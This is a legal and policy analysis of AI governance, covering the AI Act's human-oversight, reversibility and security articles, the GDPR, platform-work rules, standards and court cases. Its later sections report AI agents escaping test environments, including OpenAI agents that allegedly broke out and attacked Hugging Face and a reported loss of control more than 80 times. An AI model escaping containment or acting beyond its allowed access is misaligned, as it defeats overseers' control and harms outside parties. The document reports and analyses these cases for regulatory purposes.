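The third declaration, from the EU, relies on the AI Act and adds that other EU law "may also apply". The EU's position is more definite than Ukraine's because the AI Act is a long and detailed regulation. The convention's reach over companies in the EU therefore depends heavily on the Act's categories, dates and exemptions. If the EU postpones a duty in the Act, as it did in 2026 for hiring software, it also postpones part of its promised implementation of the convention.

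A critic could object that the convention's procedural safeguards apply wherever an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights, even when the AI Act does not list the use as high-risk. The EU could answer that its data protection and anti-discrimination laws fill the gap. Nobody can test that answer under the convention until it enters into force.

#### National security

Unlike the exclusion of national defence, the national security exception can cover ordinary office work, because it depends on the purpose of an activity. Suppose a ministry uses the same software to score applicants for a post in its tax office and for one in its intelligence service. The convention covers the tax office recruitment, but the government could argue that the intelligence recruitment protects national security. It could argue the same about a private contractor that screens staff for a secret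 project.

A party could exempt its intelligence service's software from its AI rules, but human rights law would still forbid using that software to discriminate. However, the party first judges what its own security interests are, and the convention has no court to overrule it.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of promises by companies, which President Donald Trump also signed. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for AI in general. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the other signatories as leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

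The text is a page long, plus signatures. It applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, and sets out four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
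4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The accord requires a board committee to "oversee" the people who run the controls, so a company's own directors supervise it, with an outside check. People affected by an AI system's decision get no right to have a person review it. The accord is stronger than most international texts in one respect, because its first layer covers training as well as deployment, and the older frameworks give nobody a specific task during training. However, none of the four layers requires anyone to halt a training run.

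The agreement also covers security, but mostly in the sense of protecting others from AI systems, whereas the ethics frameworks mean protecting AI systems from attackers. The passage quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and commits the companies to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) describes the controls as a way "to thwart any hacking attempts", which readers could take to mean that the companies promised to keep hackers out.

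The wording fits what had just happened. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed cases of their models reaching systems outside their test environments. The closest the accord comes to reversibility is the promise to remedy any problems the checks find. A company could keep that promise by repairing its model without undoing what the model had done to anyone else's system.

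#### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The News International notes that it states no consequences for a company that ignores it, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Some press reports use stronger language. The Free Press Journal writes that the document "mandates" the four layers and that companies are "required" to adopt the first, but the companies set this requirement for themselves. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order that, unlike the accord, imposes a legal duty, requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

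Trump also spoke of a committee of about ten people to watch over the enterprise and a person to oversee the agreement. The accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

The signatories and their critics judge the pact differently. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that companies were "accepting responsibility". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center argued that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

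Pascal's argument is stronger on the narrow question of what the signatures show. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. Promising to continue requires little of them. The outside audit could be the most demanding part, because people the company doesn't employ might find that its controls don't work. But the company chooses its own auditor, and the four layers don't include publishing the result.

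### Why states agree, and why they ratify slowly

UNESCO's 193 members adopted a long recommendation without a vote against it, while the Framework Convention had one ratification after more than two years. This contrast gives some support to the view that governments prefer principles to obligations. The treaty's drafters removed the right to human review during the negotiations, reportedly to win signatures, and the treaty still has far fewer backers than the UNESCO text.

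But the comparison is unfair to the convention because ratifying it takes longer than joining a consensus, which a delegation can do in an afternoon. Ratification usually involves ministries, lawyers and a parliament, and some governments change their laws first to avoid being in breach from the first day. The EU took 20 months to ratify, although its main AI law was complete before it signed.

A better comparison is the Convention on Cybercrime, another Council of Europe treaty that also needed five ratifications, including three from member states, to enter into force. It opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force 31 months later, in July 2004. At the age the AI convention had reached in October 2026, the Convention on Cybercrime had four ratifications, while the AI convention had one. Ratification of the AI convention has therefore been slow even for a Council of Europe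 treaty.

Part of the difference is procedural. The first five states to ratify the cybercrime treaty were Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania. None of them was an EU member at the time, but all except Albania are now. The EU has acted on the AI convention in place of its 27 member states, including these four, so there was one ratification where there might have been several early ones.

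This doesn't explain the 15 Council of Europe members that have signed for themselves. Seven of them, including Norway and the United Kingdom, signed on the first day and had still not ratified when the database recorded its list. They may be reluctant. Norway and Iceland, which adopt much of the EU's market law, may also prefer to settle how the AI Act applies to them before they accept a treaty on the same subject. The dates alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but each country's draft laws and parliamentary papers could, because they would show any preparations to ratify.

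A signature also says less about a country's position once its government changes. The United States signed the convention in 2024, under President Biden, which is good evidence of what his administration would accept but poor evidence of what the country will do now. It also led a UN resolution on AI that year, but has since voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel and given notice to leave UNESCO. It has not ratified the convention, which as a treaty would normally need a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

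Ratification doesn't always mean that a party had to change much, either. The EU ratified first and had the least to change, because it had already passed the law through which it promised to apply the convention to companies. If Japan or Canada ratified and then passed a law giving rejected job applicants a human review, that would be stronger evidence that the convention had changed what a government was willing to do.

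## Laws that make the principles binding

The EU promised to apply the Framework Convention to companies through the AI Act, but the Act leaves the expert group's seven principles non-binding. Recital 27, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 27* reproduces in full, describes them that way. Recitals are part of a law's preamble and aren't binding themselves. This one encourages companies, universities and campaign groups to take the principles into account, and says they can serve as a basis for codes of conduct.

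Those codes are voluntary too. Article 95 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the AI Act as first adopted, requires the member states and the AI Office, a part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, to encourage companies to draw them up. The maker of a spam filter, for example, may promise to follow the oversight rules for high-risk systems, the 2019 guidelines, or neither.

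A principle binds under the AI Act only where an article turns it into a duty. Human oversight has one such article and security has two, but reversibility has none.

### The general principles that Parliament wanted

The European Parliament tried to put the principles into the articles of the draft AI Act. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). One amendment, Article 4a, would have required everyone who develops, sells or uses AI to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, beginning with human agency and oversight. It would have applied to all AI systems, including those that recommend films as well as those that score CVs.

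The article disappeared during negotiations with the Council of the EU. Its loss mattered less than its broad scope suggests. Under the wording published by the European Parliament (2024), makers of high-risk systems would have complied by meeting the Act's detailed requirements. Everyone else could have used technical standards or codes of conduct, "without creating new obligations". A regulator would therefore have struggled to fine a company under the article, although a court might have used it to interpret the rest of the Act.

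Recital 27 lists seven principles but explains only six, leaving out accountability. The article in Parliament's amendment explained the same six in nearly the same words. The negotiators seem to have moved the definitions from an article that imposed a weak duty to a recital that imposes no duty.

In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus added a new Article 4a to the AI Act. It covers the processing of sensitive personal data to detect bias, a different subject from that of the earlier Article 4a.

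### Human oversight, clause by clause

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems and is mainly a rule about design, so the provider has to meet it. Its first paragraph, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The article does not give anyone the power to halt a training run. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before an output takes effect.

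The second paragraph sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a recruiter screening accountants with a tool built for warehouse jobs.

The third paragraph requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Either of two types of measure is enough if it suits the risk. The provider can build oversight into the software, for example with a screen on which a recruiter confirms each rejection, or it can identify measures for the employer to carry out, such as rereading a sample of rejected CVs every week.

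The fourth paragraph lists what the people in charge must be able to do:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a stop button or something similar

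The whole list in Article 14 carries the qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate", which resembles the OECD's wording. But under Article 14, a regulator that disagrees with a company about what is appropriate can fine the company. The list also combines the expert group's models of oversight without choosing among them. A recruiter must be able to reverse any of 2,000 rejections, but Article 14 doesn't require her to read them all.

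The second item is much harder to check than the fourth because it concerns a state of mind rather than a power. A provider could print a warning about automation bias above every score and argue that it had met the requirement. A related recital, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, goes a little further and calls for mechanisms that guide people in deciding "if, when and how to intervene".

The fifth paragraph, the strictest, covers remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people at a distance, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. For example, a stadium that used cameras to spot banned fans could not turn a man away if only one steward had confirmed the software's match.

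The two-person rule is the only part of Article 14 that forbids acting before a person has checked. But it does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in those areas can lead to an arrest, while at the stadium it makes someone miss a football game.

### What the employer must add

Article 14 gives the recruiter a button, and Article 26 obliges her employer to put someone suitable in charge of it. Besides the competence, training and authority already described, the overseers must have the necessary support. The employer must also:

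- use the system according to the provider's instructions
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative enough for the purpose
- monitor the system
- keep the logs it controls for at least six months
- tell its workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work
- tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system to make decisions about them or to help make them

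If the employer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. For example, if the head of recruitment notices that the software rejects almost everyone with a foreign degree, Article 26 would probably require the employer to stop using it, while the expert group's guidelines would treat stopping as good practice.

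Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them. The rejected applicant can't use the Act to make the recruiter reconsider, even though the recruiter can reverse the rejection.

### What is left of reversibility

The AI Act imposes no general duty to make an AI system's actions reversible. It addresses reversibility mainly in Article 14, which requires that the person overseeing a system be able to "reverse" its output. If recruiting software rejects an applicant, for example, the recruiter must be able to reinstate her. Unlike Parliament's 2017 reversibility model, the clause doesn't require the software to record which of its actions it can undo, and it provides no remedy for an email that has already gone out.

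Two narrower provisions also address reversibility. Under Article 7, when the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must take into account how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. Under Article 60, a company that tests certain high-risk systems on the public before selling them must ensure that the systems' predictions and decisions can be effectively reversed and disregarded. This requirement is stricter than Article 14 because the effects themselves must be reversible, but it applies only to tests.

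The Act covers the withdrawal of a whole system better, although it treats this as product safety. A provider that finds its high-risk system breaches the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

The Omnibus also changed how these rules apply to robots, the machines Parliament had in mind in 2017. It took machinery out of the AI Act's ordinary high-risk regime. According to a recital in EUR-Lex's text of the amending regulation, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the EU's separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. The drilling robot may therefore get an equivalent of the stop button, but it is unlikely to get an undo function, because the articles the Commission has to copy don't require one.

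### Security for systems and for models

Article 15 is more detailed about attacks than any of the general ethics frameworks. High-risk systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life cycle, and must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider has to take measures against:

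- data poisoning, where an attacker manipulates the training data
- model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs made to cause a mistake
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers adversarial examples, such as white text hidden in a CV. A system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements for digital products counts as meeting the matching requirements in Article 15.

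Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital lists theft of the model, accidental leaks and circumvention of safety measures among the dangers.

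A hiring tool built on such a model can come under both articles. Its provider would answer for the CV-scoring system under Article 15, and the model's developer would answer for the model under Article 55. The developer's duty started much earlier, on 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027. Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 14 and covers loss of human control only as one of the risks to assess.

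### Dates, older systems and fines

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight prohibitions; duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules; Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions, on sexual images made without consent and on child abuse material |
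| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14, 15 and 26 for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for AI in certain regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The Omnibus postponed the duties for the listed uses by 16 months and those for the regulated products by 12. The reasons given in its recitals are late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The Commission had proposed to link the start date to a decision that standards were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council rejected this and insisted on fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

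The exemption for older systems also covers identical copies bought later. Under Recital 39 of the Omnibus, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model lawfully reached the EU market. If a software company sold its first copy of a scoring system in November 2027, an employer that bought an identical copy in 2029 would still fall outside the high-risk duties. The exemption covers "operators", which includes deployers as well as providers.

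The exemption for older systems ends when a system's design changes significantly after the starting date. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) uses the phrase "substantially modified" instead, and a recital of the original Act treats the two ideas as equivalent. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. An older system may never have had this assessment. Hiring software changes often, so the exemption may not last long in practice, but a provider has a reason to describe each update as minor.

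Breaches of the duties in Articles 14, 15 and 26 carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million. The Omnibus extends to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, the rule that already applied to smaller companies, under which the maximum is the lower of the two figures. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3.6 million. The often-quoted maximum of €35 million or 7% applies only to the prohibited practices.

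The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025 the Act had required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. Companies now only have to take measures to "support" that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. A recruiter may therefore oversee hiring software with very little understanding of it, at least until Article 26 applies.

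### Data protection law, already in force

Article 22 of the GDPR applies regardless of these dates. It gives people the right to contest a fully automated decision and have a person review it, which is closer to a right of reversal than anything in the AI Act. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, higher than the AI Act's fine for breaching its human oversight requirements.

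The Dutch data protection authority used this law in August 2026 to fine Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. Uber's systems had blocked drivers temporarily on suspicion of fraud, and temporarily or permanently because of low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions, and drivers lost their income while they were blocked. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) adds that Uber had failed to inform the drivers properly.

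Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine is the second-largest under the GDPR so far, but it came six years after a French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. A right to human intervention is less useful to drivers when a regulator takes that long to act on it.

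The case also shows that Article 22 is strong when no person is involved in a decision, as at Uber. A violation would be harder to prove against an employer whose recruiters look at each rejection for a few seconds, because the authority would have to show that their involvement made no real difference.

### Platform workers and the right to correction

The strongest EU rules on correcting automated decisions protect people who work through apps. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, lists human oversight among its aims. Article 10 requires platforms to have enough competent people with the authority to oversee their automated systems and override decisions, and it protects those people from dismissal for doing so. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

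Under Article 11, a worker can ask the platform to review a decision, and the platform must reply in writing, with reasons, within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent a repeat, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

The directive provides for reversibility after the event more fully than any AI ethics framework discussed so far. A courier who gets her account back after a month can't work the shifts she missed, so under the directive she gets money instead. The directive also covers genuinely self-employed workers, although much of the political argument was about who counts as an employee.

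Someone whose application to join a platform is rejected, like the applicant to Amazon Mechanical Turk, may still have no right to review. The directive gives that right to people who perform platform work, and a rejected applicant has not yet performed any. But a court might read the directive as covering applicants, since its definition of automated decisions includes recruitment.

The larger obstacle is that a directive needs national legislation. All but four member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet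 and Bacciarelli, 2026) counted only three, without Lithuania.

Some of the other member states are close to transposing the Platform Work Directive. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main provisions of a Czech law to start on 1 January 2027. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had published no draft by late September, although its upper house had asked for a bill. The EU's Court of Justice can eventually fine a state that transposes the directive late.

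Until Germany passes a law to implement the directive, a courier in Berlin generally can't rely on it against a private platform, while a courier in Tallinn can use the Estonian law. Both can use the GDPR if no person was really involved in the decision. The directive would help the Berlin courier most when a person took part, because it also covers decisions that software only supported.

### South Korea, Italy and China

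South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's duties for hiring systems. It lists hiring among the uses of "high-impact" AI, and Article 34 requires companies that provide such AI to have people manage and supervise it. An employer that only uses the product probably counts as a user and does not have this duty. The largest administrative fine is 30 million won (less than €20,000), and a company that breaches the supervision duty generally risks a fine only if it ignores a government order. Another article requires developers of the largest systems to manage risks throughout the systems' life cycle.

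Italy has enacted nearly what the European Parliament attempted with Article 4a. Article 3 of Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, requires human oversight and intervention for AI systems in general, and treats cybersecurity throughout the life cycle as an essential precondition. But under the same article, the law creates no obligations beyond those of the AI Act, so the general principle adds little for a private employer. Other articles are more definite. In courts, for example, the judge must always decide how to interpret the law, assess the facts and rule on the case.

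China has several binding rules but no single AI law. Article 24 of its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, resembles the GDPR's Article 22. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means. These rights are much narrower than the one in the 2021 ethical norms, which let people suspend an AI system's operation at any time. Companies that seriously breach the law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of their annual turnover.

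### One employer on two dates

Suppose the employer with the CV-scoring software is a private company in the EU, and the product first went on sale in March 2026. The hiring rules start on 2 December 2027. The company's duties on the following day depend on whether it still uses that product unchanged or has bought a new one that first went on sale that day.

| Duty | 6 December 2026 | 3 December 2027, old product | 3 December 2027, new product |
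|---|---|---|---|
| Let a rejected applicant obtain human intervention and contest a fully automated decision (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep applicants' data secure (GDPR) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support staff's knowledge of AI (AI Act) | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Assign trained overseers with authority (AI Act) | No | No | Yes |
| Suspend use if it endangers fundamental rights (AI Act) | No | No | Yes |
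| Tell all applicants that a high-risk system is in use (AI Act) | No | No | Yes |
| Explain the system's role in a rejection (AI Act) | Probably not | No | Yes |

The first row assumes that the company has a valid exception under Article 22. Without one, fully automated rejections are unlawful on both dates. The answer in the third row is "probably" because a lawyer could read the exemption for older systems as covering the literacy duty as well. The answer in the last row is "probably not" because the Omnibus postponed only the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, not Article 86 itself.

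On both dates, the company must also obey the AI Act's prohibitions. It can't, for example, use software that infers applicants' emotions from their faces in a video interview.

The provider, rather than the company, must ensure that the new product has the powers listed in Article 14 and the protection against attack required by Article 15. The company should therefore ask the seller when the first copy of that model reached the EU market, because that date determines which of the last two columns applies.

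If the company responds to the new rules by having a recruiter seriously consider every application, it will probably satisfy its oversight duty. But the decision will no longer be fully automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR won't apply. If the recruiter rejects an applicant after looking at her low score, she can ask for an explanation under the AI Act, but neither law gives her a second review.

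## Court cases, standards and other routes to legal effect

Salvatore Grimaldi, who had worked in Belgium, had a hand condition that did not fit Belgium's list of occupational diseases. It seemed to fit a European list, but the Commission had only recommended that list to the member states. In *Salvatore Grimaldi c/ Fonds des maladies professionnelles* (1989), the European Court of Justice held that recommendations gave him no right he could rely on in court, but that national courts are "bound to take them into consideration", especially when they help to interpret national law that implements them or when they supplement binding EU rules.

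A non-binding text can therefore decide a case when the binding law has two plausible readings. But *Grimaldi* concerned a formal recommendation by an EU institution, and the AI ethics frameworks of the OECD, UNESCO, the European Parliament and the High-Level Expert Group are not in that category. A judge may consider them, although *Grimaldi* doesn't require it.

### Judges who cite AI principles

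In Colombia, an appeal judge had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for the treatment of a boy with autism. He put legal questions to ChatGPT and copied the questions and answers into his reasons. In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (2024), the Corte Constitucional de Colombia found that this did not breach the right to due process, because the judge had reached his decision before he turned to ChatGPT.

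The Court consulted UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation, among other international texts, and set out criteria for judges who use AI, including human control and a rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. It ordered the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura (2024), which administers the courts, to send the ruling to every judicial office in the country and to write guidelines, which the Consejo adopted in December 2024. UNESCO's principles thus influenced a binding order, but its legal force came from Colombia's constitution, and the Court could probably have reached the same result without UNESCO.

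Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled in 2019 on an algorithm that had assigned teachers to schools far from home. It referred to the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, though not to its clause on reversibility. It also required a human contribution capable of checking, confirming or refuting the automated decision, which it described with the engineers' term "human in the loop". Here too, the binding rule came mainly from another source, the GDPR.

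Such cases show how a court used a principle in one dispute, but not how often courts do so. They are also an unrepresentative sample. The Colombian judge's use of ChatGPT came to light because he included the conversation in his judgment. If he had pasted in the answers without saying so, his work might never have been reviewed.

### When is a person really involved?

Companies could easily avoid the GDPR's rule on fully automated decisions if any human signature were enough to exempt a decision. In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), a bank had refused someone a loan after a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court of Justice rejected this argument because the bank usually can't explain how the agency calculated the score and, on SCHUFA's reading, the agency would have owed the borrower no explanation.

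The Court didn't say how strongly a bank must rely on a score before the score itself counts as the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test two weeks later to software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. Advisers at the employment agency formally made the final decisions, but the judges sent the case back for a closer look at how far the software's result determined those decisions.

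Amsterdam's Court of Appeal examined human review at Uber in April 2023, three years before the Dutch fine. Uber said that employees had looked at the cases of drivers it suspected of fraud. The court found that the employees' part in the decisions was little more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what they knew or were qualified to judge.

Suppose a recruiter receives 1,400 proposed rejections from the scoring software and overturns seven, or 0.5%. This low rate could mean that she approves rejections without properly reviewing them, or that the software is nearly always right. A court would learn more from how long she spent on each CV, whether she saw anything besides the score, and whether her manager ever complained when she disagreed with the software.

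An applicant also needs to know what to contest. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. If the decision came under Article 22, a rejected job applicant could use the ruling to find out, for example, that two years at home with a child had lowered her score by 15 points.

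### Technical standards

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to reverse a high-risk system's output, but a programmer can't tell from it what the screen should look like. European technical standards are supposed to fill in such details. They are voluntary, and private organisations write them, but they can acquire legal effect in five steps:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
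2. A joint committee of experts drafts it.
3. National standards bodies publish the draft for comment.
4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fifth step, it is a harmonised standard. Article 40 of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the July changes, gives a system that follows such a standard a presumption of conformity. A regulator must presume that the system meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them, but can still try to prove otherwise. A company can ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but that usually costs more and makes the outcome less certain.

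One AI standard has completed all five steps. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced a standard on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard covers how a company organises its work, so it creates no presumption that a recruiter can overrule the software.

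The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, has reached the third step. Germany's standards institute published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The experts originally planned a single standard for logging, transparency and human oversight, which the Institute for Standardization of Serbia still lists. According to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, they later split it, and the part on logging was due for public comment in February 2025 but was not released for comment until May 2026. If the oversight standard is also late, sellers will have no presumption to rely on when the duties for hiring systems start.

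The draft is much more specific than any ethics framework. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists separate requirements for disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. It also has clauses on how quickly a person must be able to react, on overloaded overseers and on testing for automation bias. For biometric identification, it has a clause on keeping reviewers independent of each other, since a second check adds little if the second reviewer copies the first.

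The draft includes three kinds of oversight measure: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. An important question is when review after the event will be enough, since it comes too late to stop a rejection email from being sent.

A committee of technical experts is thus settling a question that legislators left open. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness from the organisations doing this work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on oversight. In 2024 the Court of Justice held in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P) that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in access to them. That case concerned toys, but the argument for access seems at least as strong for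 a standard that helps determine whether a rejected applicant's case is reviewed.

According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will be primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. An employer that buys compliant software still has its own duties under Article 26 of the AI Act. A separate international document, in DIN's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight, but it creates no presumption of conformity under the Act unless the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

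### Broken promises

A company that publishes AI principles may also create legal trouble for itself by not following them. Article 6(2)(b) of Directive 2005/29/EC, the EU's law on unfair commercial practices, covers companies that break a code of conduct. A breach is misleading if:

- the company has undertaken to follow the code
- the commitment is firm and verifiable, not just an aspiration
- the company tells consumers that the code binds it
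- the breach is likely to affect what a consumer decides, such as whether to buy

If the maker of a paid app for improving CVs advertises that it follows an industry code under which a person checks every CV within 24 hours, an authority can verify that claim. It can't verify compliance with a code that only commits the maker to "human-centred AI". Most of the wording in the frameworks is similarly vague, which made them easy to sign but also makes them hard to enforce.

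The provision also protects only consumers, so it covers neither the job applicant, who isn't buying anything from the employer, nor the employer, which buys its software as a business. A company might argue that principles it wrote for itself aren't a "code of conduct", but a false claim about its product can still be misleading under the same article's general rule.

In the United States, a 1914 law lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) act against deceptive practices without relying on an AI ethics code. In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo app. It alleged that the company had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. The order came closer to reversibility, in the sense of withdrawing a system, than most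 of the ethics frameworks do.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has since made some promises binding by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's allegation that OpenAI broke this law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A law like this gives developers good reason to make their promises vaguer when they revise their frameworks.

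### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI over this on 16 November. The state Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance. It includes no claim for negligence or for breach of an ethics framework.

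California alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it ran its tests under strict control and with constant oversight. By the state's account, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and that the company told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

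Public nuisance covers conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the public, whether or not the defendant made a promise. California argues that others should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. If a judge accepts this argument, public nuisance law would apply to AI systems that are still being tested, which Article 14 of the AI Act does not cover.

California wants a court order, restitution and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley (2026), *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total would be small unless the court counts a great many violations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (quoted at length in Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI,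 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on these claims, so for now the case shows only what California alleges and which law it thinks it can use.

Four days earlier, four nonprofits had gone further and asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems, and they quote the companies' own executives on the dangers.

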